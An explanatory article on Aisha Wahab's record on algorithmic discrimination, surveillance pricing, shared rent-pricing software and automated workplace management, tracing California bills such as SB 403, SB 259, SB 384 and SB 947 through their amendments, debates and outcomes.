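# Aisha Wahab on AI and algorithms as a civil-rights and labor issue

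## Wahab's career and the 2023 caste-discrimination bill

Aisha Wahab is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from the San Francisco Bay Area and a former California state senator. Her record on artificial intelligence mostly concerns prices. In the state Senate she wrote SB 259 and SB 384, bills on software that sets prices, and voted for other senators' bills on software that employers use to manage workers. She has described algorithms as a means of unequal treatment and corporate power, which places her work in the tradition of civil-rights and labor law.

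Before entering politics, Wahab worked in business development for Bay Area startups and then as an IT consultant. She served on the Hayward City Council from December 2018 to December 2022, then represented a state Senate district running from Hayward to Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. In the Senate she chaired the Public Safety Committee and, from 2025, the Housing Committee. No remarks by her on facial recognition or other police surveillance technology have been found from the Public Safety hearings of 2023 and 2024. She entered the U.S. House on September 2, 2026, after a special election.

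Two years before the pricing bills, Wahab wrote SB 403, a bill against caste discrimination. It had no provision on algorithms, and any connection to the later bills is an inference from the texts. But it would have amended the two statutes that a Californian would invoke against a biased algorithm, and it clearly shows how Wahab argues about discrimination.

### The Unruh Act and FEHA

The Unruh Civil Rights Act of 1959 entitles everyone in California to full and equal service from businesses, regardless of protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids unequal treatment. The act lists fourteen, including sex, race, ancestry and disability, and courts treat the list as examples rather than a complete set. The Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), enforced by the state's Civil Rights Department, covers jobs and housing. Both laws also apply when someone discriminates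 because of a mistaken belief about a person's characteristics. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Discrimination on the basis of caste* (2023), an analysis of SB 403, gives the example of an employer who punishes a worker because the employer wrongly believes the worker is of a particular race.

Lawyers divide discrimination into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord turns away an applicant on learning her ancestry. Disparate impact is harm that a seemingly neutral rule does disproportionately to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The California Supreme Court considered a claim of disparate impact in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991). Tamela Harris and Muriel Jordan, who lived on public assistance, sued landlords who required a monthly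 income of at least three times the rent. The apartments rented for $275 to $360, so even the cheapest required an income of $825, and Jordan had $698. The rule didn't mention sex, but the plaintiffs argued that it fell harder on women, who earned less on average and headed a disproportionate number of the families on public assistance.

The court ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that a plaintiff under Unruh must prove intentional discrimination. It relied partly on the Act's exemption for standards that apply alike to people of every sex, race and so on, because disparate-impact claims challenge standards of that kind. The Act also allows damages of up to three times the actual loss, and the court took this as a sign that the legislature had intentional wrongs in mind. Unequal effects can still be used as evidence of intent. The court expressly left open whether FEHA follows a different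 rule.

After *Harris*, the legislature made an exception for disability by adding a clause to Unruh that makes any violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act a violation of Unruh too, as the California Supreme Court (2009) recounted in *Munson v. Del Taco*. A plaintiff who relies on that clause need not prove intent. FEHA's housing provisions go further and forbid discriminatory effects for every characteristic they list, regardless of intent. A business can defend itself by showing that the practice is necessary to its operation and actually serves that need, but the decision must also consider any feasible alternative that would discriminate less. A tenant in Jordan's position could try a discriminatory-effects claim under FEHA today, though not under Unruh.

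The California Court of Appeal considered how the intent rule applies to software in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from women and older people. Facebook replied that its tools were neutral and at most had a disparate impact, and the trial court agreed. The appeals court reversed. According to the complaint, Facebook required advertisers to choose an age range and a gender for their audience, and its delivery algorithm then weighed age and gender heavily even when the advertiser had set no limits. The court reasoned that a tool that expressly sorts people by sex is not neutral, and that the pursuit of profit does not excuse it. At that stage the court had to take the allegations as true, so it made no finding on how Facebook's system worked. The California Supreme Court declined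 to review the decision in January 2024, according to *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* (2024), a notice from Outten & Golden, a law firm on the plaintiff's side.

Under *Harris* and *Liapes*, software can breach Unruh by using sex or age as an input, but probably not by using a ZIP code to reach much the same result, unless the plaintiff can prove that someone chose the ZIP code for that purpose. This gap matters a good deal for prices because Unruh is the law that governs shops.

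### How SB 403 placed caste within ancestry

Caste is a system of social rank by birth. It is most closely associated with India and Hinduism, but caste divisions exist in other faiths and countries too, as Fortune (2023) noted. Dalits, once called "untouchables", are at the bottom of the South Asian system. Wahab introduced SB 403 in February 2023 as a placeholder on ancestry discrimination and turned it into a caste bill in March. KQED's *California Would Become First State to Outlaw Caste Discrimination Under New Bill* quotes her at the launch calling caste discrimination "a social justice and civil rights issue".

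The version that the Senate passed in May, by 34 votes to 1, made caste a separate protected characteristic. In July the Assembly Judiciary Committee amended the bill to take "caste" off the lists of protected characteristics and put it in a definition of "ancestry", which Unruh and FEHA already listed. The final text, the California Legislature's *Discrimination on the basis of ancestry* (2023), says that ancestry includes "lineal descent, heritage, parentage, caste, or any inherited social status". It defines caste as a person's perceived rank in any social order based on inherited status. The bill added these definitions to Unruh, FEHA and the Education Code, and added ancestry to the traits named in the state's equal-rights policy for public schools. It also declared that these changes only clarified existing law.

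The committee's analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 403* (2023) reproduces, argued that defining "ancestry" to include caste would have the same legal force as listing caste separately. In 2011 the legislature had brought gender identity into the Unruh Act by defining "sex" to include it, and courts have fully protected it since. Including caste under ancestry would also make it less conspicuous in the statute, which the committee hoped would ease the concerns of many South Asian Californians.

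Wahab's office resisted, telling the committee that ancestry was not an "appropriate" category for caste because the two are distinct. The committee reasonably found this "somewhat perplexing", since Equality Labs, the Dalit civil-rights group that was the bill's main sponsor, itself described caste as something a child inherits from its parents. By August Wahab had accepted the change, at least in public. She told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a statement that adding caste to ancestry "brings clarity to the law". The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 55 votes to 3, and the Senate approved the amended version on September 5 by 31 to 5.

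### The case for naming caste

In support of the bill, Wahab told the Senate committee that constituents had described caste discrimination at work and in schools, healthcare and housing, and that Dalit women had received death and rape threats for speaking out. Living in the United States, she wrote, "does not mean biases that originated elsewhere are not present here". She also argued that although existing law covers caste, its failure to mention caste explicitly produces an "inequitable application". A claimant with good evidence can still lose if the judge thinks the statute does not cover caste.

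As a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. California law already forbids discrimination by ancestry, and caste is a matter of ancestry.
2. Caste discrimination happens in California, and employers, schools and judges do not reliably recognize it as something the law forbids.
3. Naming a form of discrimination in the statute makes people more likely to recognize it.
4. So the statute should name caste.

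The bill's co-sponsors included the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company, and the Asian Pacific American Labor Alliance. The California Labor Federation wrote that freedom from caste discrimination "is inextricably tied to workers' rights", and listed wage theft, harassment and trafficking among the abuses that Dalits face at work. In her own statements to the committees, Wahab listed the workplace alongside schools and housing but made no separate labor argument.

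The most bitter objection was that the bill singled out South Asians, and Hindus in particular. The Senate committee had called the definition neutral because it covered every caste system and a person of supposedly high caste could sue as readily as a Dalit. In its *June SB 403A Opposition Letter* (2023), the Hindu American Foundation replied that the category itself is not neutral, and quoted findings in earlier versions of the bill that tied caste to South Asia and its diaspora. The Assembly removed most of those findings. Vikram Amar, then dean of the University of Illinois law school, had raised a related constitutional concern in what he called preliminary thoughts. A neutrally worded law can still be invalid if it affects an ethnic group unevenly and its makers wanted to harm that group. This test, like Unruh's, requires intent, and the Assembly committee thought it would be hard to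 show that Wahab or her supporters wanted to harm South Asians.

That seems right as law, but it does not answer the complaint about stereotypes, which the committee itself found more compelling. Many opponents said they had left caste behind when they emigrated and resented the assumption that they had brought it with them. Most Americans who hear "caste" will think of India, however broad the definition, and the committee conceded that the supporters' own materials encouraged this.

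Some Dalits opposed the bill too. The Dalit Bahujan Solidarity Network wrote that most of its Californian members did not identify as Dalit, and feared that the bill would force the label on them. The bill's wording answers this concern fairly well. Its definition depends on *perceived* caste, so claimants need not accept any caste identity and need only show what the other person believed and did. Opponents also feared that the state would start asking about marriages, since the definition mentions social restrictions on whom one may marry. The Senate committee replied that a hiring manager who asks about a spouse's surname may be trying to find out an applicant's caste, and that under this clause the question could serve as evidence against the manager.

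### The evidence on caste discrimination in California

The legislature had little evidence for the second premise. Supporters relied most on a 2018 survey by Equality Labs, the bill's main sponsor. It found that one in four Dalits in the United States had been verbally or physically assaulted because of their caste, one in three Dalit students had faced discrimination during their education, and two in three Dalits had faced it at work. The committee analyses repeat these figures without giving the sample size or explaining how Equality Labs found its respondents, and the survey covered the whole country, not just California. The Ambedkar-Phule Network of American Dalits and Bahujans, which opposed the bill, complained that nobody had gathered "reliable data". Judging by those analyses, the complaint seems fair, but the lack of reliable data doesn't show that discrimination is rare.

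A second survey, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2021, played a much smaller part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited it in a footnote to show that Muslims, Buddhists, Sikhs and Christians also fall into India's legal caste categories. This is evidence against the claim that caste is a purely Hindu matter, but it doesn't show how common caste discrimination is in California.

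Supporters and opponents of the bill both cited the Cisco case in support of their position. In October 2020 the state's civil-rights agency sued Cisco Systems and two of its supervising engineers. It alleged that the supervisors had discriminated against an employee, "John Doe", because he was a Dalit, and that the company had failed to act once it knew. In January 2023 the supervisors asked the court to sanction the agency. They said that it had made unfounded assumptions about their caste, that another Dalit had received a job Doe was denied, and that the agency had not sued a white supervisor who had allegedly ordered some of the disputed work. In April the agency moved to drop its claims against the two engineers. Its case against the company continued and was in mediation in July 2023, and no court had ruled on whether the discrimination took place.

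The case therefore gave the legislature little proof that caste discrimination occurs. It was better evidence that the legal status of caste was disputed, because Cisco had first argued that existing law did not cover caste at all. Wahab wanted to rule out that defense. Opponents pointed out that the court had let the case go ahead anyway, but one trial court's refusal to dismiss a suit does not bind other judges.

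In 2022, about two dozen Dalit tech workers in the United States told Reuters that colleagues inferred their caste from surnames, hometowns, diet and religious practice, and passed them over for jobs and promotions. The Civil Rights Department, however, told the legislature that it received relatively few complaints expressly about caste. That is equally consistent with caste discrimination being rare and with Wahab's theory that it is common but its victims do not know they have a claim.

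### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 7, 2023, despite a month-long hunger strike by its supporters (CalMatters, 2023). He wrote that the bill was "unnecessary" because caste discrimination was already illegal under the existing categories, which state law requires courts to read liberally.

This reply is weaker than it looks, since Wahab had granted from the start that existing law covers caste. She argued that some judges and employers would not recognize this, and a governor's interpretation does not bind a court. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Deems Caste Bias Already Illegal, But Case Law Is Scarce* (2023) reports that some lawyers and law professors thought clarification would help because so few courts had ruled on the question. Still, the committee analyses cited no California judge who had dismissed a caste claim because the law did not mention caste. Wahab was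 asking the legislature to act on a risk with little evidence of how often it materialized. The veto stood, and the bill died in January 2024.

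## Prices set by algorithm: discrimination and collusion

In 2025 Wahab wrote two bills on pricing software, neither of which became law. SB 259 concerned a single seller that charges two customers different prices for the same thing, and SB 384 concerned competing sellers that use the same program and may end up charging similar prices.

SB 259 dealt with surveillance pricing, the use of a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price. Under dynamic pricing, the price instead changes for everyone with demand, as it does for concert tickets.

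### How SB 259 changed

SB 259 was introduced on February 3, 2025 as one sentence of intent. The California Legislature's *Affinity-based algorithmic pricing* (2025), the introduced text, stated a plan to ban prices that target a group of consumers by "explicit or perceived characteristics gathered from personal data". It called such pricing "discriminatory", and the official digest described the Unruh Act as relevant existing law. The word "perceived" also fits Unruh, which covers mistaken beliefs about a person. This version would have had no legal effect, but it was the closest SB 259 came to being a civil-rights bill.

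On March 24 Wahab replaced it with the Fair Online Pricing Act, which would have banned prices based on a device's hardware, condition (including battery level), installed software or location. The new text no longer mentioned groups or characteristics, and the March and April rewrites also dropped the reference to Unruh. The bill now regulated the data used to set a price, regardless of who the customer was, so prosecutors would not have had to prove intent. But it would not have covered a seller who bought a marketing profile listing a customer's ethnicity and based the price on that.

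The March text also required a link beside each price to a list of all the data used to generate it. This was arguably the most valuable provision for civil rights, since an Unruh plaintiff must prove intent and a list that included ancestry would be strong evidence of it. CalMatters' *SB 259* (2026), which gives the successive versions, shows that an April amendment replaced the link with a notice, "Price generated with an algorithmic pricing system". The wording became "Price personalized with your personal information" on June 13, and the notice was removed on June 19. Another April amendment helped civil-rights plaintiffs a little by making clear that the bill's duties were in addition to those in other laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from that month, *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025), gave Unruh as an example of such a law.

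The exceptions for location grew over time. In April they covered travel distance and surge pricing, and by July they covered differences in cost or demand generally. A September 5 amendment banned location data only when a seller used it to draw inferences about the consumer. This allowed most uses of location but still banned the one closest to discrimination, guessing who people are from their location. But a prosecutor would have had to show that the seller made such a guess, which may be nearly as hard as proving intent.

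The committee analyses of SB 259 from April to July 2025 all list Wahab herself as the sponsor, though some later reports call the bill union-sponsored. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes it and lobbies for it. The California Federation of Labor Unions had joined as a supporter by June and provided Wahab's witness at a hearing, which may explain the confusion.

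### Wahab's case

In her written statement to the committees, Wahab said that companies were using "our own phones and computers against us", and that a low battery, a type of browser or a neighborhood should not determine a price. On competition, she argued that businesses that can work out how much "they can squeeze out of a customer" no longer need to improve their products.

She came closer to a civil-rights argument on June 24, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She said that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, had charged more in ZIP codes with many Asian American residents, and that corporations were studying how device data could serve as "proxies for other data points". Her example was the density of wireless connections as a sign of socioeconomic status. She said such pricing was unfair to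 "an average person, including those on a fixed income".

Elsewhere she spoke mainly of corporate power. In July she told another committee that "our devices are being weaponized against us" for the profit of large corporations, according to The Markup (2025). In a press release, the Office of Senator Aisha Wahab (2025) presented SB 259 as part of an affordability package for Californians tired of "being taken advantage of by corporate interests". She brings up race as one example of what companies will do with data.

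At the June hearing, Assemblymember Liz Ortega called this kind of pricing "modern-day redlining", a reference to the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black and immigrant neighborhoods. Wahab thanked her but did not adopt the term.

Wahab also chose to enforce SB 259 through consumer law. The state attorney general and local prosecutors would have enforced it under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Customers could have sought refunds or court orders, but not the damages that Unruh allows. Wahab explained that she was worried about small "mom and pop" businesses that use a tool somebody else created.

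### Three cases of "discrimination"

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges customers different prices for the same good for reasons other than cost. Students and pensioners often benefit from it. In civil-rights law, "discrimination" means unequal treatment tied to a protected characteristic. Wahab's phrase "discriminatory pricing" could mean either, and the difference matters a good deal when assessing particular prices.

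Unruh almost certainly does not apply to a ride-hailing app that charges more when a phone is about to die, because a low battery is a passing state of a phone and nothing like ancestry or disability. SB 259 would have banned this price outright. The price is exploitative because the seller profits from a customer's urgency, and calling it discrimination adds little. The evidence that it happens is also thin. LexisNexis quotes Wahab telling a committee that "a low battery will give consumers a higher price". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025) reports that investigations have documented apps treating battery level as a sign of urgency, but the one pricing example it gives is an accusation against Uber.

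Civil-rights language fits The Princeton Review's pricing better. A 2015 ProPublica investigation, cited by the Senate Judiciary Committee, reported that the company charged between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on ZIP code and that Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to get a higher price. Ortega's comparison applies here because pricing by neighborhood produced a racial disparity. Under *Harris*, however, the disparity would not violate Unruh without proof that the company meant to charge Asians more.

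SB 259 would probably not have prevented the Princeton Review's price differences either, even though they were Wahab's leading example. As the Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained, the bill left sellers free to set prices using information that customers supplied. A travel site could offer a discount to anyone who selected Sacramento as their departure airport, but not to people whose phones showed that they were in Sacramento. The Princeton Review asked shoppers to type in their ZIP codes. The bill would have applied only if the company had read the location from the shopper's device, and even then the company could have defended price differences that reflected regional costs.

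In the last case, a seller directly uses national origin to set a higher price. Unruh already forbids this because national origin is on its list of protected characteristics, and after *Liapes* the seller could not defend itself by saying that software did the sorting. SB 259 would have mattered only if the seller had inferred national origin from the device, such as from its apps. A prosecutor could then have relied on the seller's use of forbidden data without addressing motive.

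So the bill would have had the most effect in cases that involved no protected characteristic. It would have added to civil-rights law when a seller used device data as a proxy for race, but not when the seller used a ZIP code typed into a form.

### How common is surveillance pricing?

The main evidence before the legislature came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies, mostly firms that supply pricing tools and advice to other businesses, to hand over information, and its staff published initial findings in January 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025) reports that at least 250 businesses had adopted technology capable of surveillance pricing, and that businesses using it had seen revenue rise by 1 to 5 percent. The figure does not show how many of the 250 used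 the technology to set individual prices. Some of the FTC's most striking examples were hypothetical, such as a store that shows new parents the more expensive baby thermometers first.

The committee relied on a 2021 study by Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan of George Washington University as evidence of unequal effects by race. They combined records of about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago with census data on the neighborhoods. Fares were 0.32 standard deviations higher in neighborhoods with more nonwhite residents and 0.28 higher in poorer ones. But the largest difference was by age, with fares 0.69 higher where residents were younger. Fares were also higher in better-educated neighborhoods. That pattern looks at least as much like a response to demand as like racial bias, and the committee conceded that nobody outside the companies could tell which it was. The trip records also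 describe neighborhoods, not individual riders, so they can't show surveillance pricing. SB 259 expressly allowed ride-hailing companies to charge more where local demand was high, so it might well have left these fares unchanged.

Other evidence comes from single cases. Target's app raised the price of a television by $100 when the shopper was in a Target parking lot, and the company later paid $5 million to settle a California case about false advertising and unfair business practices. A reporter for SFGATE found a hotel room that cost $511 more per night for a San Francisco user than for one in Phoenix. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the opponents' letter also appeared to confirm that businesses price by device, battery life and location, because they had written that the bill would force companies to "overhaul their pricing models". This reads too much into the phrase, because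 the bill at that point restricted nearly all use of location, which many businesses use for ordinary reasons.

In December 2025 the advocacy groups Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported on a newer, more systematic test, in which 437 volunteers checked the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 percent. Instacart said the differences came from randomized price tests and did not depend on personal data. If so, this was not surveillance pricing, and SB 259 would not have stopped it.

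### The opponents' case

More than twenty business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. Their main argument was that shoppers would lose discounts. The California Business Roundtable's *Stop SB 259 (Wahab)* warned that companies unable to offer targeted discounts would raise "baseline prices" for everyone.

A small example shows when this is right. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply, and Ana would pay up to $50 for it and Ben up to $30. A seller limited to one price would charge $50 and earn $30 from Ana, because selling to both at $30 would earn only $20. Ben would go without. With personal prices he can buy at $30, so a ban would hurt him and do nothing for Ana. But if Ana would pay only $35, the seller's best single price is $30, and personal pricing takes another $5 from her. Which effect is larger depends on the market. The Assembly privacy committee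 cited research suggesting that personal pricing can lower prices where firms compete hard and all have the same data. It expected personal pricing to raise prices where one firm knows much more than its rivals.

Wahab replied, correctly, that discounts for veterans, seniors and the general public could continue as long as they did not depend on device data. But this did not fully answer the objection. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had given the example of a discount for people with older phones, who tend to have less money. SB 259 would have banned that discount along with the surcharge.

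The coalition also complained of compliance costs, saying companies would have to rebuild their pricing systems, and argued that no list of exceptions could anticipate every legitimate use of location. At the June hearing the Chamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, asked Wahab to drop location from the bill but was willing to leave in the hardware and software provisions. Wahab refused but kept adding exceptions, and the September amendments addressed much of this complaint.

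Finally, opponents said existing law was enough, but supporters had the stronger argument on this point. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people opt out of the sale of their data and limit the use of their precise location, but it exempts many smaller businesses and leaves consumers to act individually against each company. It also expressly permits price differences that reasonably reflect the value of a customer's data. Committee staff found no California law that directly covered the practice.

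### What became of the pricing bills

SB 259 passed every vote on its pricing text: 11 to 1 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, 30 to 9 in the full Senate on May 28, and 10 to 4 and 8 to 3 in two Assembly committees. In August The Markup described it as "coasting through the Legislature". On September 12, 2025, as the year's session was ending, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, for reasons not listed in the official history.

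In August 2026 Wahab had the pricing text of SB 259 deleted and replaced with penalties for interfering with mail ballots. The governor signed that version, still numbered SB 259, on September 19.

A broader bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward, AB 446, also did not become law in 2025. It would have banned individual prices based on personal information gathered through electronic surveillance, whether or not the data came from the shopper's device, with exceptions for loyalty programs and group discounts. On August 29, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to grocery prices, according to the National Law Review. In 2026, Consumer Reports cosponsored a new bill, AB 2564. Retailers warned that it could still ban popular coupons, such as those stores send to people who leave items in an online cart. The bill advanced to the Judiciary Committee, according to an automated hearing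 summary by Citizen Portal.

Other states moved faster. No state banned surveillance pricing in 2025, but several did in 2026, as Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports noted in *Why surveillance pricing bans are suddenly gaining traction this year*. The article links the bans to the rising cost of living, which Wahab had also cited in promoting SB 259.

### SB 384 and shared pricing software

Wahab's other bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act, dealt with algorithms that recommend or set prices. The danger arises when competitors use the same one, especially if it draws on confidential data from each of them.

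Suppose two landlords, A and B, each own 100 similar apartments in the same town. The table gives A's monthly income at two possible rents, and B's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2,000** | 95 apartments let, $190,000 | 100 let, $200,000 |
| **A charges $2,200** | 80 let, $176,000 | 90 let, $198,000 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by charging $2,000. The same is true of B, so competition keeps both rents at $2,000. Each landlord would earn $8,000 more if both charged $2,200, but neither can risk raising its rent first. Now both subscribe to the same program and give it their rents and vacancies. It recommends $2,200 to each, and each accepts, expecting the other to do the same. Tenants pay $200 more a month, and ten more apartments stand empty.

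This harm is collusion, because tenants have lost the benefit of competition between A and B. Every tenant faces the same higher rent whatever their ancestry or sex, so no tenant can point to another whom the landlord treated better. The usual remedy for discrimination, charging everyone alike, would change nothing. The higher rent may well hurt poorer tenants most, as the income rule in *Harris* did, but it would still be collusion if all the tenants were rich.

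Antitrust law is also hard to apply to the example. The Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on prices, but A and B may never have spoken, and each can say it independently bought a useful product. The US Justice Department faced this kind of problem in 2024, when it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. SB 384 would have restricted certain uses of the software itself.

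The bill was one of several on the subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2025) for July 16 also lists SB 52, on algorithms and rental terms, and SB 295, on algorithmic collusion. The Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped SB 384 at the end of August. The committee does not usually explain such decisions, and its *Preliminary Results* (2025) marks bills only as "Hold in committee". A likely reason is that the legislature was already advancing AB 325, Aguiar-Curry's bill on the same problem, but this is an inference from the timing.

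Governor Newsom signed AB 325 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It amends the Cartwright Act to cover any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone else into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint need only make an agreement plausible and does not have to rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

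A tenant of landlord A could therefore get a case into court more easily than before. To win, the tenant would still have to prove that A and B had agreed in some way to follow the program, or that someone had coerced one of them to follow it. If each landlord accepted the recommendation only because it seemed profitable, AB 325 may not apply, and the rent would stay at $2,200.

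## Automated management and the power of workers

Wahab voted for three workplace bills by two other senators. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 7 (2025) and SB 947 (2026), both on automated decision systems (ADS), software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote SB 951 (2026), on layoffs caused by AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which had also backed SB 259, sponsored all three.

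### Wahab's votes and statements

Wahab voted for SB 7 in the Judiciary and Appropriations committees in spring 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). She voted for it again on September 12, when the Senate gave it final approval, 28 to 9. On May 14, 2026, she supported SB 947 and SB 951 in the Appropriations Committee. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists her among the 29 senators who passed SB 947 on May 19. The Senate approved the bill's final version 28 to 10 on August 31, two days before she joined the House, but the published tally gives no names.

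These votes show little about Wahab's own reasoning, because no Democrat voted against the bills in any of the roll calls that name her. No speech or statement by her about the three bills has turned up, nor has any bill of her own on AI at work. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) does not list her among that bill's three coauthors.

In 2026 Aisha Wahab's campaign for Congress promised union jobs, apprenticeships, free occupational training and stronger enforcement against employment discrimination. The platform does not mention AI. Her one known line on AI and jobs is on another campaign page, *Fighting for the Right Issues*, which lists AI among the high-paying fields she wants to educate people for. She presents AI there as a source of jobs, whereas the unions behind SB 951 were worried about job losses.

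Her record on labor in general is much fuller. She wrote SB 261, a 2025 wage-theft bill that added penalties for employers who leave wage judgments unpaid. The campaign also credits her with protecting workers from "employer influence", apparently a reference to SB 399, her 2024 bill to stop employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about politics or unions. Our Revolution's *Aisha Wahab for Congress (CA-14)* says labor unions give her top marks, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus PAC expects her to champion expanded union rights. Her support for unions does not show that she has a settled view of software that ranks workers.

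### Discrimination, control and replacement

People who call AI a labor issue may mean that it discriminates against some workers, gives employers more control over all of them, or replaces them. The law treats these harms differently.

Amazon found in 2015 that its hiring software had learned to exclude women, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The company had trained the software on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. A Californian rejected by such a program could sue under FEHA, which covers disparate impact in employment.

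The state's Civil Rights Council spelled this out in rules that took effect on October 1, 2025. An employer violates FEHA by using an ADS that discriminates on a protected basis, whether in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer did any.

FEHA does not protect workers from software that is equally harsh on everyone. A warehouse program that counts every minute away from a workstation may wear down the whole workforce without singling out any group. The Assembly committee also described Perceptryx, a tool that analyzes employee surveys and personnel data to flag the groups or locations most likely to unionize. An employer with that information can respond before the workers have organized. The remedies for this kind of control are collective bargaining and labor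 standards that protect every worker, such as California's 2021 law against warehouse quotas that leave no time for bathroom breaks.

The labor bills come closest to Wahab's own work on prices when they deal with pay. McNerney's example was ShiftKey, an app that offers shifts to nurses. By his account, it looks at how often and how quickly a nurse accepts shifts, then offers the lowest wage that the nurse is likely to take. This mirrors surveillance pricing, except that the company uses personal data to find the least a worker will accept instead of the most a shopper will pay. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026), the version of the bill that Wahab supported in May would have let employers base pay on individual data only if the data related directly to the job or the difference in pay reflected the cost of doing the task. As far as is known, Wahab has not drawn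 the parallel with surveillance pricing herself.

Wahab's votes for SB 7 and SB 947 support the claims about discrimination and control, since each bill addresses both issues. Her committee vote for SB 951 supports the claim about replacement. In her own statements, she opposes discrimination at work only in general terms.

### SB 947 in a warehouse

At an April 2026 hearing, Yvonne Fernandez of the labor federation said that Amazon's system reportedly flags workers who exceed their allowed time away from their stations by a few minutes and automatically generates the paperwork to fire them. CalMatters transcribed the hearing in *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026).

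Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and its rules start on July 1, 2027. From then on, the warehouse may not dismiss Luis based on the flag alone. If the warehouse relies primarily on the flag, a person must corroborate it. If that person can't corroborate the flag, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the warehouse may not use it.

The person can corroborate the flag with a supervisor's evaluation, a witness interview or Luis's personnel file, but also with the same data the program used. A manager could therefore open the log, see that Luis was away for six extra minutes, and approve the dismissal. If Luis had stopped to help an injured colleague, the manager would probably learn that only by asking him, which the law does not require. Until August the bill required an independent investigation, which would have made such a cursory approval harder.

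When the employer tells Luis he is fired, it must give him a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS and that a human corroborated the result, and it must list someone to contact. He gets no warning before the decision and no right to appeal it. He can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data, but not for a copy. If a faulty badge reader caused the flag, he could easily miss the error in a description, though he might have spotted it in the log itself.

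SB 947 limits prediction only a little. The warehouse may not use an ADS to infer Luis's protected characteristics, such as his religion or a disability. It also may not use one to "predict and take adverse action against" him for exercising his legal rights, which include joining a union. SB 7 had "or" instead of "and". Read literally, SB 947 lets an employer predict who is likely to join a union as long as it does not then act against them. The employer may also predict that Luis will quit or fall behind and use that prediction in deciding his shifts or promotion.

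Luis cannot sue under SB 947, but he can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate. A public prosecutor can also bring a case. Once someone has shown that the employer used an ADS in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a substantial advantage for Luis because he cannot inspect the warehouse's software.

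It is less certain that anyone will take up his complaint. The Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 of them would cost about $5.1 million, or roughly $18,000 per case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can add punitive damages. The office assumed that the bill would also cover independent contractors, so the actual number of complaints may be lower.

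The law does not apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this exemption to win protections the law leaves out, such as a right of appeal.

### The veto of SB 7 and the cuts to SB 947

Newsom had vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He agreed that unregulated use of ADS could harm workers, but objected that the bill required notices from businesses "using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He wanted to see how well the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions worked before adding another law.

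McNerney dropped the advance notices in 2026 but restored several provisions that the Assembly had cut from SB 7. The Assembly then cut them again.

| | SB 7 as vetoed | SB 947 as Wahab supported it in May 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer starts using an ADS | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on relying mainly on customer ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on pay based on individual data | No | Yes | No |
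| Ban on employment decisions based on predicted behavior | No | Yes | No |
| Covers independent contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workers can sue | No | Yes | No |
| Worker's access to data behind a dismissal | Copy | Copy | Description |

In May, Wahab therefore voted for a much stronger bill than the one that became law. The signed version keeps the human check on dismissals but does not regulate most other uses of the software. It may not help a driver who loses a bonus because a camera misread the traffic, unless the loss counts as discipline.

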